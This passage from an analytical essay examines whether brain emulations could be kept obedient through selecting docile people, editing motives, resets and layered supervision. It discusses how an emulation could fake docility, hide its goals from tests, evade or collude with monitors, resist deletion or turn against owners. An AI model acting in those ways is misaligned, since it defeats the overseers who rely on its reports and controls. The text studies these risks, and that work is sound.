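Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the book in 2021. He agrees that the neocortex learns a general model and that many basic drives come from elsewhere. His main objection is that a model with no source of motivation is not much use. Thinking consists of choices, such as which idea to pursue and when to give up on it, and something has to make one thought more worth having than another. A system that invents a new battery or runs a company therefore needs motivation as well as a model. Byrnes thinks the hard problem is giving it a motivation that stays safe, because its designers have to attach that motivation to concepts the system learned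 for itself and nobody has labelled.

Byrnes also disputes Hawkins's view that a rational neocortex restrains a primitive older brain. When a dieter refuses cake, Hawkins would say that the neocortex has overridden an old drive. Byrnes replies that the wish to be healthy or admired also gets its force from old drives, so one old drive has outweighed another. The professor who ate without appetite, only because he thought he ought to, does not clearly support Hawkins. A lifetime of ordinary drives had formed his habits and principles, and those drives may still have had a weak influence.

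The patients who sat in silence support Byrnes's point about usefulness, because they kept most of their knowledge but did almost nothing with it until somebody asked. The frontal injuries are also evidence against a clean division between an intelligent neocortex and a motivated older brain, because the tissue that EVR lost was cortex. Damage to the cingulate cortex commonly causes apathy too. An engineer who deleted everything below the neocortex would therefore leave some tissue that helps to set goals, and removing every part involved in motivation would mean deleting some of the neocortex.

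The patients are weaker evidence about whether a mind could learn without drives. They all had ordinary drives while growing up, when curiosity, ambition and fear of embarrassment probably helped them learn. Their injuries show that a mind can keep much of its knowledge after losing those drives, but not that it could have gained that knowledge without them. This limit matters less for ems than for the new machines Hawkins has in mind. A scan would copy an adult who had already learned to do accounts, so the owner would mainly need that skill to last and to keep up with changes in the job.

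### What an owner would get

If engineers could put an em into the professor's condition, which would itself require editing its motives, the em would probably form very few new final goals. It could interpret a question and plan an answer, at least when the problem was well defined. Nobody seems to have tested whether such patients would refuse a wicked request, so their ability to judge an assignment is uncertain. The professor's sense of what he ought to do suggests that some of that ability might survive.

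The em would also be much less likely to defend its own existence. Mr. M. knew he was drowning and could have saved himself with a few kicks. The planner in the off-switch example would have saved itself. An em in Mr. M.'s state would probably leave its off switch alone unless someone told it to disable the switch. The same passivity could be dangerous if people relied on the em. An em watching the water level behind a dam might notice the river rising and fail to tell anyone.

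An emulation like these patients would also be a poor employee. Many of the patients stopped an activity soon after the prompting stopped, so they lost assigned goals as well as their own. The professor comes closest to being an exception. He sometimes carried out his teaching duties, but he described this as routine and never spoke first at board meetings. KD lost his job. LD could shop and choose films after three years, but his drive had partly returned by then. None of these patients is known to have done demanding new work for long without prompting while the condition was severe.

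An owner might get round this by having a program prompt the em. If each prompt produced ten minutes of work, an eight-hour day would need only 48 prompts, which a timer could supply for almost nothing. That might be enough for checking invoices one after another. For a job such as investigating a fraud, the program would have to tell the em what to look for next, so it would need much of the intelligence and persistence that the em lacked. The combined system could then pursue goals as an agent does, even if the em by itself behaved like a tool.

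The condition can last for years. The professor did not improve in more than seven years, and the man stung by a wasp still had a "mental vacuum" about 13 years afterwards. But LD's drive partly returned without a successful drug treatment, and KD began responding to rewards within an hour of taking L-dopa, so their circuits had evidently kept some capacity for motivation. An em's owner could not assume that a mind without visible goals would stay that way, especially if its software kept modelling how a brain recovers from injury.

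Brain injuries therefore give premise (3) partial support. Reasoning, memory and skill can survive when a person has lost almost all desires of their own, but people in that state do not devote themselves to other people's goals. No known injury removes someone's private ambitions and leaves them working steadily and inventively for an employer. An owner who wants such a worker might do better to look for people whose drives are intact and who already enjoy following instructions.

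## Selecting obedient people to emulate

An owner who wants a willing worker could choose a suitable person to scan instead of altering the brain. Some people like being told what to do, work long hours and want little outside their jobs. An em of such a person might pursue almost no goals except assigned ones, and would still have the drive that the brain-injured patients had lost. Feygin and colleagues would select people mainly for kindness. Caplan predicted in 2016 that owners would select for docility, a lasting tendency to do as told and want little else, because docile workers would be more profitable.

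### Caplan's argument

Caplan started from Hanson's own assumption that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans. In his Econlib review, he asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, by which he meant humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. In July 2016 Caplan set out the rest of the argument in five steps:

1. Most humans would not see ems as human, because empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other. The law would not protect ems either.
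2. The first owners would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their own interests.
3. A self-interested owner has only one reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that he doesn't know how much each can produce.
4. Copying removes that reason. An owner could run a few dozen copies of an em, make their lives depend on the results, and punish any later copy that did worse.
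5. Humans would keep control. Treating ems kindly would cost more and more as their economy grew, and docile ems would be unlikely to organize a rebellion.

Caplan concluded that ems would be "heavily selected for docility" and would pose no serious threat to humanity, even in the long run. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he added that owners of docile slaves save the cost of frightening and torturing them. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and he thought emulation would be a quicker way to get docile slaves.

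The fourth step fits badly with the conclusion. A threat of death motivates only an em that wants to live, so Caplan's frightened worker has a strong goal of its own and a good reason to hate its owner. An em that served gladly would not need the threat. Owners might both select docile people to emulate and threaten the ems, but only the docility would make the ems safer for humans.

Caplan also wrote that ems would be "bred for docility" like farm animals. Farmers can breed animals tamer than any of their wild ancestors because they select again in every generation, but an owner who scans living people cannot get anyone more docile than the most docile person available. Mark Bahner, commenting on Caplan's (2016) report of his debate with Hanson, raised another objection to the comparison, which was that engineers can keep redesigning computers, whereas breeders cannot rebuild a cow's brain.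 A machine's abilities might therefore grow far beyond anything a farmer has had to control.

### Who would volunteer

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment as emulations or die against their will. In *The Future of Slavery*, he expects them to be high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. *Imagine A Mars Boom* makes the point with an allegory about workers who volunteer to move to Mars. The best people would be much less willing to go if they expected slavery, and many governments might not let anyone go on those terms. Hanson's best guess is that the Martians would be free, rich and famous.

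This is a good argument about the first ems, but it may not hold for later ones. If scanning stopped destroying the brain, someone could sell a copy of herself and continue her own life, and thieves could copy people without their consent. Hanson accepts that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy.

Some volunteers might also want to serve. Matt Cederholm, a commenter on Caplan's July post, asked why owners wouldn't copy people who enjoy servitude, since such people surely exist. Bahner answered that the US Constitution treats slavery as involuntary, so by definition nobody can enjoy it. That answer only affects what the arrangement is called. An owner could still look for willing servants, whether or not creating them is ethical.

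If Hanson is right about the volunteers, Caplan's reassurance fails for the first ems. They would be copies of very successful people who expected wealth and freedom, and such people are used to setting their own goals.

### Rowers and information

In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson explains why threats work badly in complicated jobs. A boss who can see every rower in a galley can whip whoever slacks. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish everyone or nobody. If he knows only when the ship arrived, luck affects the arrival time so much that a rower gains little by pulling harder.

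Suppose hard rowing costs a rower *c* in effort, and a whipping costs him *L*. He will row hard to avoid the whip only if

(*q*<sub>slack</sub> − *q*<sub>hard</sub>) × *L* > *c*

where the two *q*s are his chances of a whipping if he slacks and if he works. If the boss is watching, these might be 90% and 10%, so a whipping has to be only 1.25 times as bad as the effort. If the boss sees only the arrival time, they might be 52% and 48%. The whipping then has to be 25 times as bad as the effort, and a rower who does his best still suffers it almost half the time.

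Workers also know things their bosses don't. A ship's captain, for example, may have to choose a route based on the weather and news of pirates. To get him to use that knowledge well, the owner has to give him extra reward, which economists call an information rent. A resentful captain can also do damage that is hard to detect. Hanson thinks this is why slaves in crafts, cities and households got better treatment than field slaves, and could sometimes buy their freedom.

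Caplan explains the same history differently. He thinks owners felt sympathy for household slaves because they saw them every day, and treated craftsmen and city slaves better because they didn't know how much those slaves could produce, which owners of ems would know. Hanson replies that an owner who tests copies of an em learns only its permanent abilities. The owner also needs the em to mention what it has recently noticed, such as that a customer is about to go bankrupt, and can't learn from the test whether the em noticed it. Hanson has the better argument for skilled work, but Caplan may be right about tasks such as checking invoices.

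However, the rower example counts only against ruling by fear. For a docile rower *c* is small, and if he likes rowing it may be negative, so he rows hard no matter how little the boss can see. The harder a job is to monitor, the more an owner would gain from a worker who needs no monitoring. In a subsistence economy even small savings would matter. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that if an em earned only 0.1% more than it cost to run, a monitoring program that added 0.1% to that cost would use up the whole profit.

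### Whether docile people can do the work

Hanson also replies that docility has disadvantages. An employer has to consider a trait's overall effect. For example, tall workers can reach higher shelves, but short ones fit into smaller tunnels. Workers who never question orders save their employer arguments, but employers also want people who are creative, take the initiative and persuade others. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive when writing his book, and none claimed that robot-like people do best in modern jobs.

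Caplan could answer that docile people are bad at asking for raises, so their pay and reputation may understate the value of their work. This probably explains only part of the pattern, because rival firms would have a reason to find these underpaid workers and hire them away.

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and upset). Hanson found that they group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. These qualities are associated most strongly with high neuroticism, and also with high agreeableness and low openness. He reports that agreeable people tend to be more productive in most jobs and neurotic people less so, while the effect of openness depends on the work. An average docile worker might therefore be easy to get along with but anxious and slow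 to try anything new.

But an owner who needs only a few people to copy doesn't have to accept the average. Suppose 1% of people are docile enough, one in ten of those is calm, and one in a thousand of the calm ones has outstanding talent. Out of eight billion people, that leaves

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 8,000

These fractions are guesses, but even if talent were ten times rarer among docile people, 800 candidates would remain. Hanson imagines the em economy starting from a thousand people or fewer.

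The search would fail if the job required disobedience. A bookkeeper who reports the director's fraud without being asked shows initiative but also defies him, so someone who always does as told could not do this. Much technical work does not require defiance. For example, an engineer can be highly inventive about how to build a bridge without having an opinion about where it should go.

One of Hanson's readers mentioned the business writer Jim Collins, who found that the best company leaders combine personal humility with strong professional ambition. Ambition for the company is also a final goal, so a leader like that might resist an owner who decided to sell or close it, even if she seems ideal to copy.

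The problem is worse for managers. McCluskey estimated that a top em manager would do something like millennia of work between a human owner's daily checks. He expected companies under substantial human control to be too static to compete with companies whose managers had more discretion. Competition would then give the most power to the ems that relied least on instructions.

Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners would make docility a top priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly. In his view, either frequent rebellion or extreme docility would put slaves at a big disadvantage against free workers. But even a rare rebellion could be a catastrophe. If an em helped to seize a power grid, its owner would lose the em and perhaps his company, while everyone else would bear most of the damage. Owners would therefore have too little reason to pay for extra docility, even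 though Caplan relies on their self-interest to make ems safe.

### Slaves and Stalin's physicists

Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery to see whether competition had ever favoured docile slaves. He found no data on docility itself, but reports that buyers in the American South paid more for a slave when the seller guaranteed that the slave would not run away. This is some evidence for Caplan's view, since a slave who does not run away is at least partly docile.

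Hanson also wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected the figure for the South, where slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina.

Even accurate percentages would be weak evidence about ems. Hanson explains that most slaves in history were captured in war, and that their numbers usually fell until the next war supplied more. Owners of ems could make more just by copying a file.

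Slave owners did not always act for profit either. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson discusses a collection of advice that owners in the American South wrote for one another. He got the impression that they used most threats of pain to enforce rules that had little to do with output, such as whom a slave could marry and when to wash. If ems' owners enjoyed obedience for its own sake, they might choose docile ems even if this reduced their profits. Hanson thinks stronger competition would reduce this kind of control if it is inefficient and spread it if efficient.

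Caplan's main evidence that fear can produce complex work is the Soviet nuclear programme. In his reply about *The Age of Em*, he calls it "just one example, but a powerful one". He accepts that slaves in Soviet and Nazi camps usually produced little, but says the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to maximize output.

The threat to the programme's scientists was real. *Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of David Holloway's history of the programme, says Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief in charge, carried a list of physicists to execute if the bomb failed. But the review also says the physicists were closely imitating the American bomb, and Carnegie Corporation's 1995 summary of Holloway's book says stolen secrets helped them. The programme is therefore poor evidence that frightened people invent well.

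Beria's scientists also had reasons to work besides fear. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says their motives were complicated and describes privileges that led less fortunate Russians to call them *chocolatniki*. Fear didn't solve the owner's information problem either, since Beria, according to PBS, distrusted what his scientists told him about their own work.

The later careers of these physicists are more relevant to whether emulations would derive their own goals. According to the review, the huge hydrogen bomb tests frightened some of the scientists, and Andrei Sakharov then began to turn into a dissident. He had served the state for years before he began to judge what it asked of him, so a long record of useful service doesn't prove that a person is docile.

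### How much of Hanson's scenario depends on docility

Caplan told Hanson that if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew the pages from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and lowered his estimate to 80%.

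Hanson counted differently, setting aside four of the 23 passages that Caplan had quoted because they involved a misreading, a dispute over a word or no verdict. Caplan rejected 12 of the other 19, which gives the book an error rate of 63%. Half of those rejections depended on ems being like robots, and without them Hanson put the error rate at 31%.

These percentages are weak evidence about the whole book, because the sample is only five pages and Caplan chose the passages. The individual answers show more clearly what Caplan meant by docility. His ems would be upset only by doing a bad job for their owners. They would not form groups of their own or make excuses, and they would own nothing.

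On one of the five pages, Hanson predicted that humans would retire comfortably. Caplan had argued against this prediction if ems had ordinary motives, but he called it "basically right" if they were robot-like.

### What evolution allows

The science writer Clay Farris Naff, posting as claynaff in an online reading group on Bostrom's work, objected that nobody is docile enough by nature. He argued that an emulation would keep the evolved mechanisms that stop people from working for an employer for free. Natural selection works strongly against pure altruism, which helps others but reduces the spread of one's own genes. Only limited kinds of altruism survive, such as rescuing a nephew, making a large donation that brings status, or helping a neighbour who may later return the favour.

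This argument is about what evolution tends to produce, but an owner would look for exceptions. Naff himself mentions celibate priests, whose culture has overridden a very strong instinct. People also adopt children unrelated to them and volunteer for charities for years.

His objection suggests that most willing service has conditions, even when the servant doesn't think about them. A devoted butler usually gets wages, respect and a place in the household. If an owner ran ten thousand copies of him, deleted most of them every evening and never thanked any, the copies might discover that their devotion had depended on fair treatment. An owner would need to test for this under actual working conditions.

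### Testing for disobedience

A few dozen copies might be enough to measure how fast an em works, because every copy produces some work to measure. They would reveal much less about how often it disobeys. If the chance of disobedience in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves possible at 95% confidence, one sets this equal to 5%:

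(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

After 3,000 runs without any disobedience, the true rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a million runs would include about 1,000 acts of disobedience.

| Trial runs, all obedient | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Acts of disobedience in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8% | 80,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
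| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Large trials would be easy if emulations were cheap to run. At the running costs estimated in 2026, though, 3,000 trials of one subjective hour each would cost $12 million to $48 million, and three million would cost $12 billion to $48 billion.

The formula also assumes that each run gives new information, but runs of identical copies may not. If the software has no random element, two copies with the same memories and inputs will do the same thing. An owner who put 100 copies through each of 30 situations would have 3,000 clean runs but only 30 different tests, so the em could still disobey in nearly 10% of situations.

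For the same reason, a whole workforce could disobey at once. Suppose an owner has 1,000 ems. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of disobeying on any given day, the owner will deal with about one case a day. If they are identical and all respond to a trigger that occurs on one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but nearly three years might pass without trouble before all 1,000 disobeyed together. For a docile person, the trigger might be an order from someone she respects more than her owner, such as a priest or her father.

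Applicants could also pretend to be docile. The first ems might become wealthy and be copied millions of times, which would attract ambitious people. Suppose one applicant in 100 is truly docile and two in 100 are ambitious and very good at hiding it. If only these three pass every test, two-thirds of the people selected will be ambitious. Months of observation would catch some of them, but people have kept up pretences for longer when the reward was large enough.

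### What docile ems would still want

If selection worked, it would mainly make ems less likely to judge their assignments and refuse them. A docile em would be easier to manage, but also more dangerous if a criminal or thief controlled it, because it might obey whoever seemed to be in charge.

A docile em would still make plans, because its work requires them. It would probably not disable its off switch, because that would openly defy its owner. But it might use harmful means to meet a target, as the Wells Fargo staff did, especially if it thought its owner wanted it to.

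Obedient emulations would also still have to interpret their instructions, and a wish to please could distort how they do it. An emulation told to "report any problems" might decide that its manager didn't want to hear about a small one. If docile people are also more anxious than average, they may be especially likely to hide mistakes.

Docility would only partly prevent ems from acquiring new final goals. Someone who wants little may never become ambitious, but she can still grow fond of her colleagues or adopt the wishes of the people around her. Nearly all of those people would be ems, probably including her immediate boss. McCluskey expected em managers to sympathize with their em employees, but was less sure that they would sympathize with humans. If an ambitious manager turned against the human owners, docile workers would be more likely than stubborn ones to obey the manager.

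## Altering, resetting and supervising emulations

An owner who cannot find a docile enough person to scan could scan an ordinary one, then alter the emulation's motives, reset it to an earlier state after each job, or have someone watch it work. Employers of humans can do these things only weakly, because they can't edit a person or restore an earlier version. Most people would also think it wrong to do these things to a human, and that objection could matter as much as whether the methods work.

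### Altering motives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "emulation modulation" for adjusting an emulation's inherited goals with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs, or by other means. Drugs already change people's motives to a limited extent. Bostrom thinks this work would go faster with emulations, because engineers could reach every part of the brain directly and run controlled experiments.

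A digital drug could be as simple as a changed number. Suppose *w* is the normal strength of a connection between two neurons, and *d* is how much the dopamine present would boost it. The working strength might then be

*w* × (1 + *k* × *d*)

where *k* is 1 in an unaltered em. Setting *k* to 0.5 would halve dopamine's effect. A programmer could do this in one region for one hour and undo it exactly. She could also start two copies from the same saved state, alter one, and give both the same week of work. No drug trial on humans has ever had such a good control group.

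But a change to *k* strengthens or weakens many wants together. The patients with damaged basal ganglia lost interest in work, food and music alike. To weaken an em's wish to go on existing without weakening its wish to balance the books, the programmer would need the detailed knowledge of the brain that emulation was meant to make unnecessary. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, meaning software so tangled that nobody can safely change one part, and warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

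*Superintelligence 22*, an online reading group's notes and comments on Bostrom's book, raises the same doubt about precision. People who design AI from scratch worry about subtle errors in its goals. If engineers had a drug that could correct errors that small in a human-like mind, they would probably understand values well enough to specify them directly, and would hardly need the drug. One commenter also fears that emulated minds would be fragile, because evolution prepared brains to cope with ageing and internal bleeding but not with the edits that software allows. The commenter thinks a pill or two, or a very small tumour, could completely change Gandhi's view of pacifism.

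Engineers who don't understand how an emulation works might still try to alter it by testing huge numbers of edits on copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects most such experiments to leave the emulation mentally ill or less capable, though a few might make it more productive. Suppose one edit in 100,000 removes ambition and harms nothing else, and each edit takes 50 subjective hours to test. Finding a good one would take an average of about five million subjective hours, or 570 years. At the running costs estimated in 2026, that would cost between $20 billion and $80 billion. Much cheaper hardware would bring it within the budget of an ordinary research project.

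A search like this can find an edit that removes the em's ambition or one that makes the em better at hiding it, since both would pass the tests. The engineers could not tell which they had found without understanding the edited circuit.

A good edit could in principle stop an em from acquiring new final goals or judging its assignments, while leaving it able to plan and interpret. In a story by Bradley and Saad, the makers of an em called Emma give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. This would make her less able to form new final goals or judge her assignments, but also somewhat worse at her work. If she were an auditor, for example, she would sometimes have to ask herself whether she was going easy on a client because she liked him, and she might find the question too unpleasant to finish.

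The edit also determines only what the em wants at the time. The em can develop new wants if it keeps learning as humans do, but if the engineers stop it from learning, it can't keep up with changes in the tax code.

An owner might find it easier to change how an em feels about its job than to change the em's goals. Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) includes a passage predicting that digital drugs or neurosurgery would make an em's mood easy to adjust. A cheerful em would have fewer grievances, but it might still pursue goals of its own, as cheerful people do when they start companies or run for office.

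Anyone who can edit an em can also remove the restriction on its goals. An alteration is a list of changed numbers, so anyone with the list and a copy of the em can change them back, and anyone with the original scan does not need to edit anything. According to *The Age of Em*, most ems would fear mind theft because it could lead to torture or slavery. Humans would have reason to fear it too, since a thief could restore an em's ambition or make it loyal to himself. An activist might remove the restriction out of pity, and an owner might remove it if her rivals' unrestricted ems were earning more. She could guard against removal by destroying the original scan and the list of changes, but then she could not repair a bad edit.

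### Resetting

Resetting an em requires much less neuroscience. An operator saves the em in a state she trusts, runs a copy for one short task, deletes it, and starts the next task with a fresh copy. Shulman suggests saving the em regularly and reusing the state in which it was most productive. For tasks shorter than about an hour, he thinks this might multiply output severalfold, because every copy would start rested and undistracted. *The Age of Em* estimates that ems could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, so the operator would have many states to choose from. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant vacation.

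Suppose an emulation has a 1% chance in each subjective year of acquiring a final goal that conflicts with human needs. If it ran without a reset at a thousand times human speed, it would almost certainly acquire one within a calendar year, because its chance of avoiding one for 1,000 subjective years is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or only about 0.00004. A million one-hour copies would do about 114 years of work, and roughly one of them would acquire such a goal. The rate per hour worked is the same, but that copy would have less than an hour to act, and the goal would disappear when the copy did.

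Resetting an emulation to a saved state protects people only from goals that it develops from experience after that state was saved. Every copy keeps whatever the person wanted when they were scanned, along with the ability to plan and interpret. If the emulation already hated its owner when it was saved, it will still hate them after a reset.

A reset em could still judge an assignment and refuse it, but it would not remember having refused. A dishonest director could reword his request and try again. Suppose an honest bookkeeper has a 5% chance of falling for any one excuse for counting next quarter's sales in this quarter. If the director tried 60 different excuses, each on a fresh copy, the chance that at least one would work is

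1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%

Someone who can reset an emulation can try to deceive it again after it has forgotten the first attempt, which human swindlers can rarely do with their victims. If people wanted an emulation's conscience to protect them from its owner, or from someone who stole it, frequent resets would remove much of that protection.

The em also loses what it learns on the job, so later copies may have to read notes from earlier ones. A copy that runs for an hour has 83% of its time left for work if it reads notes for ten minutes, and 33% if it reads for forty. Checking invoices might need no notes, but someone investigating a fraud would need many, and would still lack the feel for a company that comes from months of dealing with its staff.

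Shulman would fix this by letting one em learn the background, saving it again, and making the short-lived copies from the new state. That state would include anything else the em had picked up while learning, such as a dislike of its manager, so the operator would have to test it again before trusting it. Notes can pass on attitudes too. "Check everything the director sends" is useful advice, but it could also make a copy distrust a director it had never dealt with.

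### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman considers emulations that, unlike most people, would not object to being deleted after an hour. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is willing to sacrifice itself for their shared aims, and he thinks some people already hold beliefs that could lead to such willingness. Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through things such as memory and character, rather than identity itself. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies.

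Someone who holds the first view might think that being deleted and restarted from the previous night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause. For example, a soldier who would die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

The survey is weak evidence. As Shulman points out, it asked only about a person's successor, not about copies that exist at the same time. The philosophers also risked nothing by answering a questionnaire. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, another discussion from the reading group, thinks it would be easy to find people who would consent to copying with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies. They would make terrible members of a superorganism, because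 their copies would also be egoists and would care a great deal about their own deletion.

Shulman expects competition to produce superorganisms even if they are rare at first. If wages fell to subsistence, a slightly more productive group could outbid everyone else for hardware, and ems that refused deletion could no longer afford to exist. Members of the group would also refrain from making unauthorized copies of themselves, so the group could profit from its skills without relying on laws against piracy. If the first em made two copies and cared equally about both, she would have a reason to make them care about each other, even if she did not care about copies in general.

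Members would be loyal to the group's aims, which might not be the owner's. An owner who copied a devoted servant might get a superorganism that served him. If he copied a fervent nationalist, he would get one that served her nation, and it might do his accounting well until his interests conflicted with the nation's. He could easily miss this loyalty in testing, because each member would calmly accept its own deletion, even though the group would fight much harder to protect the saved state from which all its members were copied.

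Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary individuals on the attacking side would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils, so for its members the war would be no worse than everyday deletion.

A government could also staff its army, police and civil service with copies of a few saved states and restore them often enough to prevent their loyalty from drifting. Shulman thinks there could be one such copy for every other resident. They might enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny, depending on who chose the saved states. He sees a possible benefit for treaties, though, because rival countries could send joint inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side, into each other's territory.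 Regular resets would stop the inspectors from taking military secrets home.

### Supervising fast minds

An owner could also leave an em's mind alone and limit what it can do. Salamon suggests repeatedly testing the same emulated person from the same starting point, then giving her a carefully defined role in a system of many ems. The system might be predictable even if its members were not, and the ems in it could work on safer kinds of AI. Bostrom describes a cautious way to make such a system more capable, in which the operators enhance a few ems first and a panel of unenhanced ems studies the effects. If the panel found that the enhancement had corrupted the enhanced ems' motives, no other ems would get it, and the corrupted ones would lose their say in important decisions.

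These plans depend on how good the tests are. Bostrom points out that engineers could validate a test only on minds no more capable than those they already had, and would then have to rely on it for more capable ones. An emulation could also hide its goals while it thought someone was watching. Recording every signal in its brain would reveal those goals only if someone could interpret the recording, which takes the same knowledge of the brain as editing it precisely.

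Fast ems would live for years between a human owner's daily checks, as McCluskey pointed out in his comment on Caplan's post. Hiring more inspectors would help, but a fast em would need a lot of them. Suppose the em works day and night at *N* times human speed, a human takes as long to check a piece of work as the em felt it took to do, and inspectors work eight hours a day. Checking a share *q* of the em's work then takes

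24 × *N* × *q* / 8 = 3*Nq* inspectors

| Speed of the em | Inspectors to check 1% of its work | Inspectors to check all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 0.15 | 15 |
| 100 times human | 3 | 300 |
| 1,000 times human | 30 | 3,000 |

The em could stop for approval instead. At a thousand times human speed, it would finish a day's work in 86 seconds. If a human then spent ten minutes reviewing each day's work, the em would still complete about 126 days of work per calendar day, roughly an eighth of what its owner had paid for. The hardware could run other ems during the reviews.

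Only other ems, or other AI, could keep up without slowing the em down. Bostrom imagines a hierarchy with one police em for every two workers, one special-police em for every two police, and so on. The number of overseers for each worker is then

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

so the hierarchy would at most double the computing bill. With one overseer for every ten ems at each level, it would add only about 11%. Each supervisor would see everything its subordinates did, stay hidden from them, and be able to pause, delete or restore them. A few humans would control the whole structure from the top. Bostrom compares the human in charge to a demented king with an incompetent court, and leaves open whether such an arrangement could last.

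The supervisors would have their own desires. A supervisor copied from the same person as the workers might side with them against the owner, while one copied from someone else might take a bribe. Supervision barely reduces an em's abilities because it leaves all four kinds of self-derived goal in place, but it protects people only if someone recognizes a harmful action in time. If an accountant invents a lease, an auditor can check the entry against the contract, but if an em drafted a thousand-page law, its reviewers might need months to notice whom it would benefit.

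### Emma's treatment

Bostrom admits that his hierarchy sounds like "a rather horrible North Korean labor camp". To make it less cruel, he suggests using only volunteers and letting any emulation withdraw at any time. Operators would store any that withdrew, promising to restart them later in much better conditions. The rest would get comfortable virtual homes and plenty of time off. He warns that a company in a highly competitive market might not be able to afford this unless its rivals had to pay for it too.

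Bradley and Saad describe what could happen without such precautions. In 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She spends millions of subjective years in confusion, some of it like dreaming or psychosis, before her thinking becomes coherent. To discover what she really wants, OpenMind then lets her believe she has escaped and gives her fake chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It makes her feel fear when she thinks certain thoughts, until she stops thinking them. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold. Copies of Emma then undergo about ten billion subjective years of further tests before mass adoption begins, and OpenMind prepares special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

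Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind brainwashes Emma, stunts her abilities and makes her suffer when it alters her. It destroys persons when it deletes copies. To supervise her, the company has to watch her constantly, confine her and deceive her, since a test of what she would do when free works best if she thinks she is free. They also say OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her for these purposes, exploiting her labour and denying her any political voice.

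Attempts to fix one wrong tend to lead to another. Saving backups of Emma would reduce the number of persons destroyed, but only by increasing the number of wrongful acts of creation. Disabling her sense of pain could make her less able to function. OpenMind might give her enough pleasure to outweigh the suffering, but Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle him to punch her. Pleasure for the final Emma would also do nothing for the copies that OpenMind had already deleted.

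Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. On current evidence, they consider it unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests at least comparable to a human's below 1%. Even at 1%, ten billion years of testing would amount to an expected 100 million years of testing someone who matters as much as a human does.

Some of what happens to Emma would be unnecessary with a faithful emulation. OpenMind has to train her out of madness because it averaged thousands of brains, whereas an accurate copy of one person should be coherent from the start. The copy would also remember volunteering, and the volunteer could have agreed in advance to the edits and resets. But the emulation might change its mind in its first minute. Holding it to the agreement would then be close to enforcing a contract for slavery. If the owner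 instead edited the emulation so that it would not object, the owner would have produced its consent.

OpenMind could say it is protecting humanity. Bradley and Saad answer that a company can hardly claim self-defence against a danger it knowingly created. Their objection is strong against the first company to build emulations, but it doesn't apply to a government that has to deal with dangerous emulations someone else made.

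### Servants who want to serve

Some philosophers think servitude would be much less wrong if the servant wanted to serve. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Petersen rejects the common view that unpaid robot labour would be a new form of slavery. He defends even the controversial practice of designing robots to want to serve human ends. Bradley and Saad describe his later thought experiment about the "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes an artificial person to any specification at the press of a button. Petersen thinks it permissible to order a person who wants above all else to serve. Making such a person would not frustrate any earlier plans of theirs, because they would not have existed before.

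Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, disagrees, even about a case designed to favor the other side. The servants he imagines enjoy their work, could leave whenever they liked, never do anything immoral, and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He argues that making them would still impair their autonomy, because every goal they had would depend on what somebody else wanted. He compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Even she would have more wishes of her own than the servants. Bales also objects that the servants would have their desires only because those desires suited their makers.

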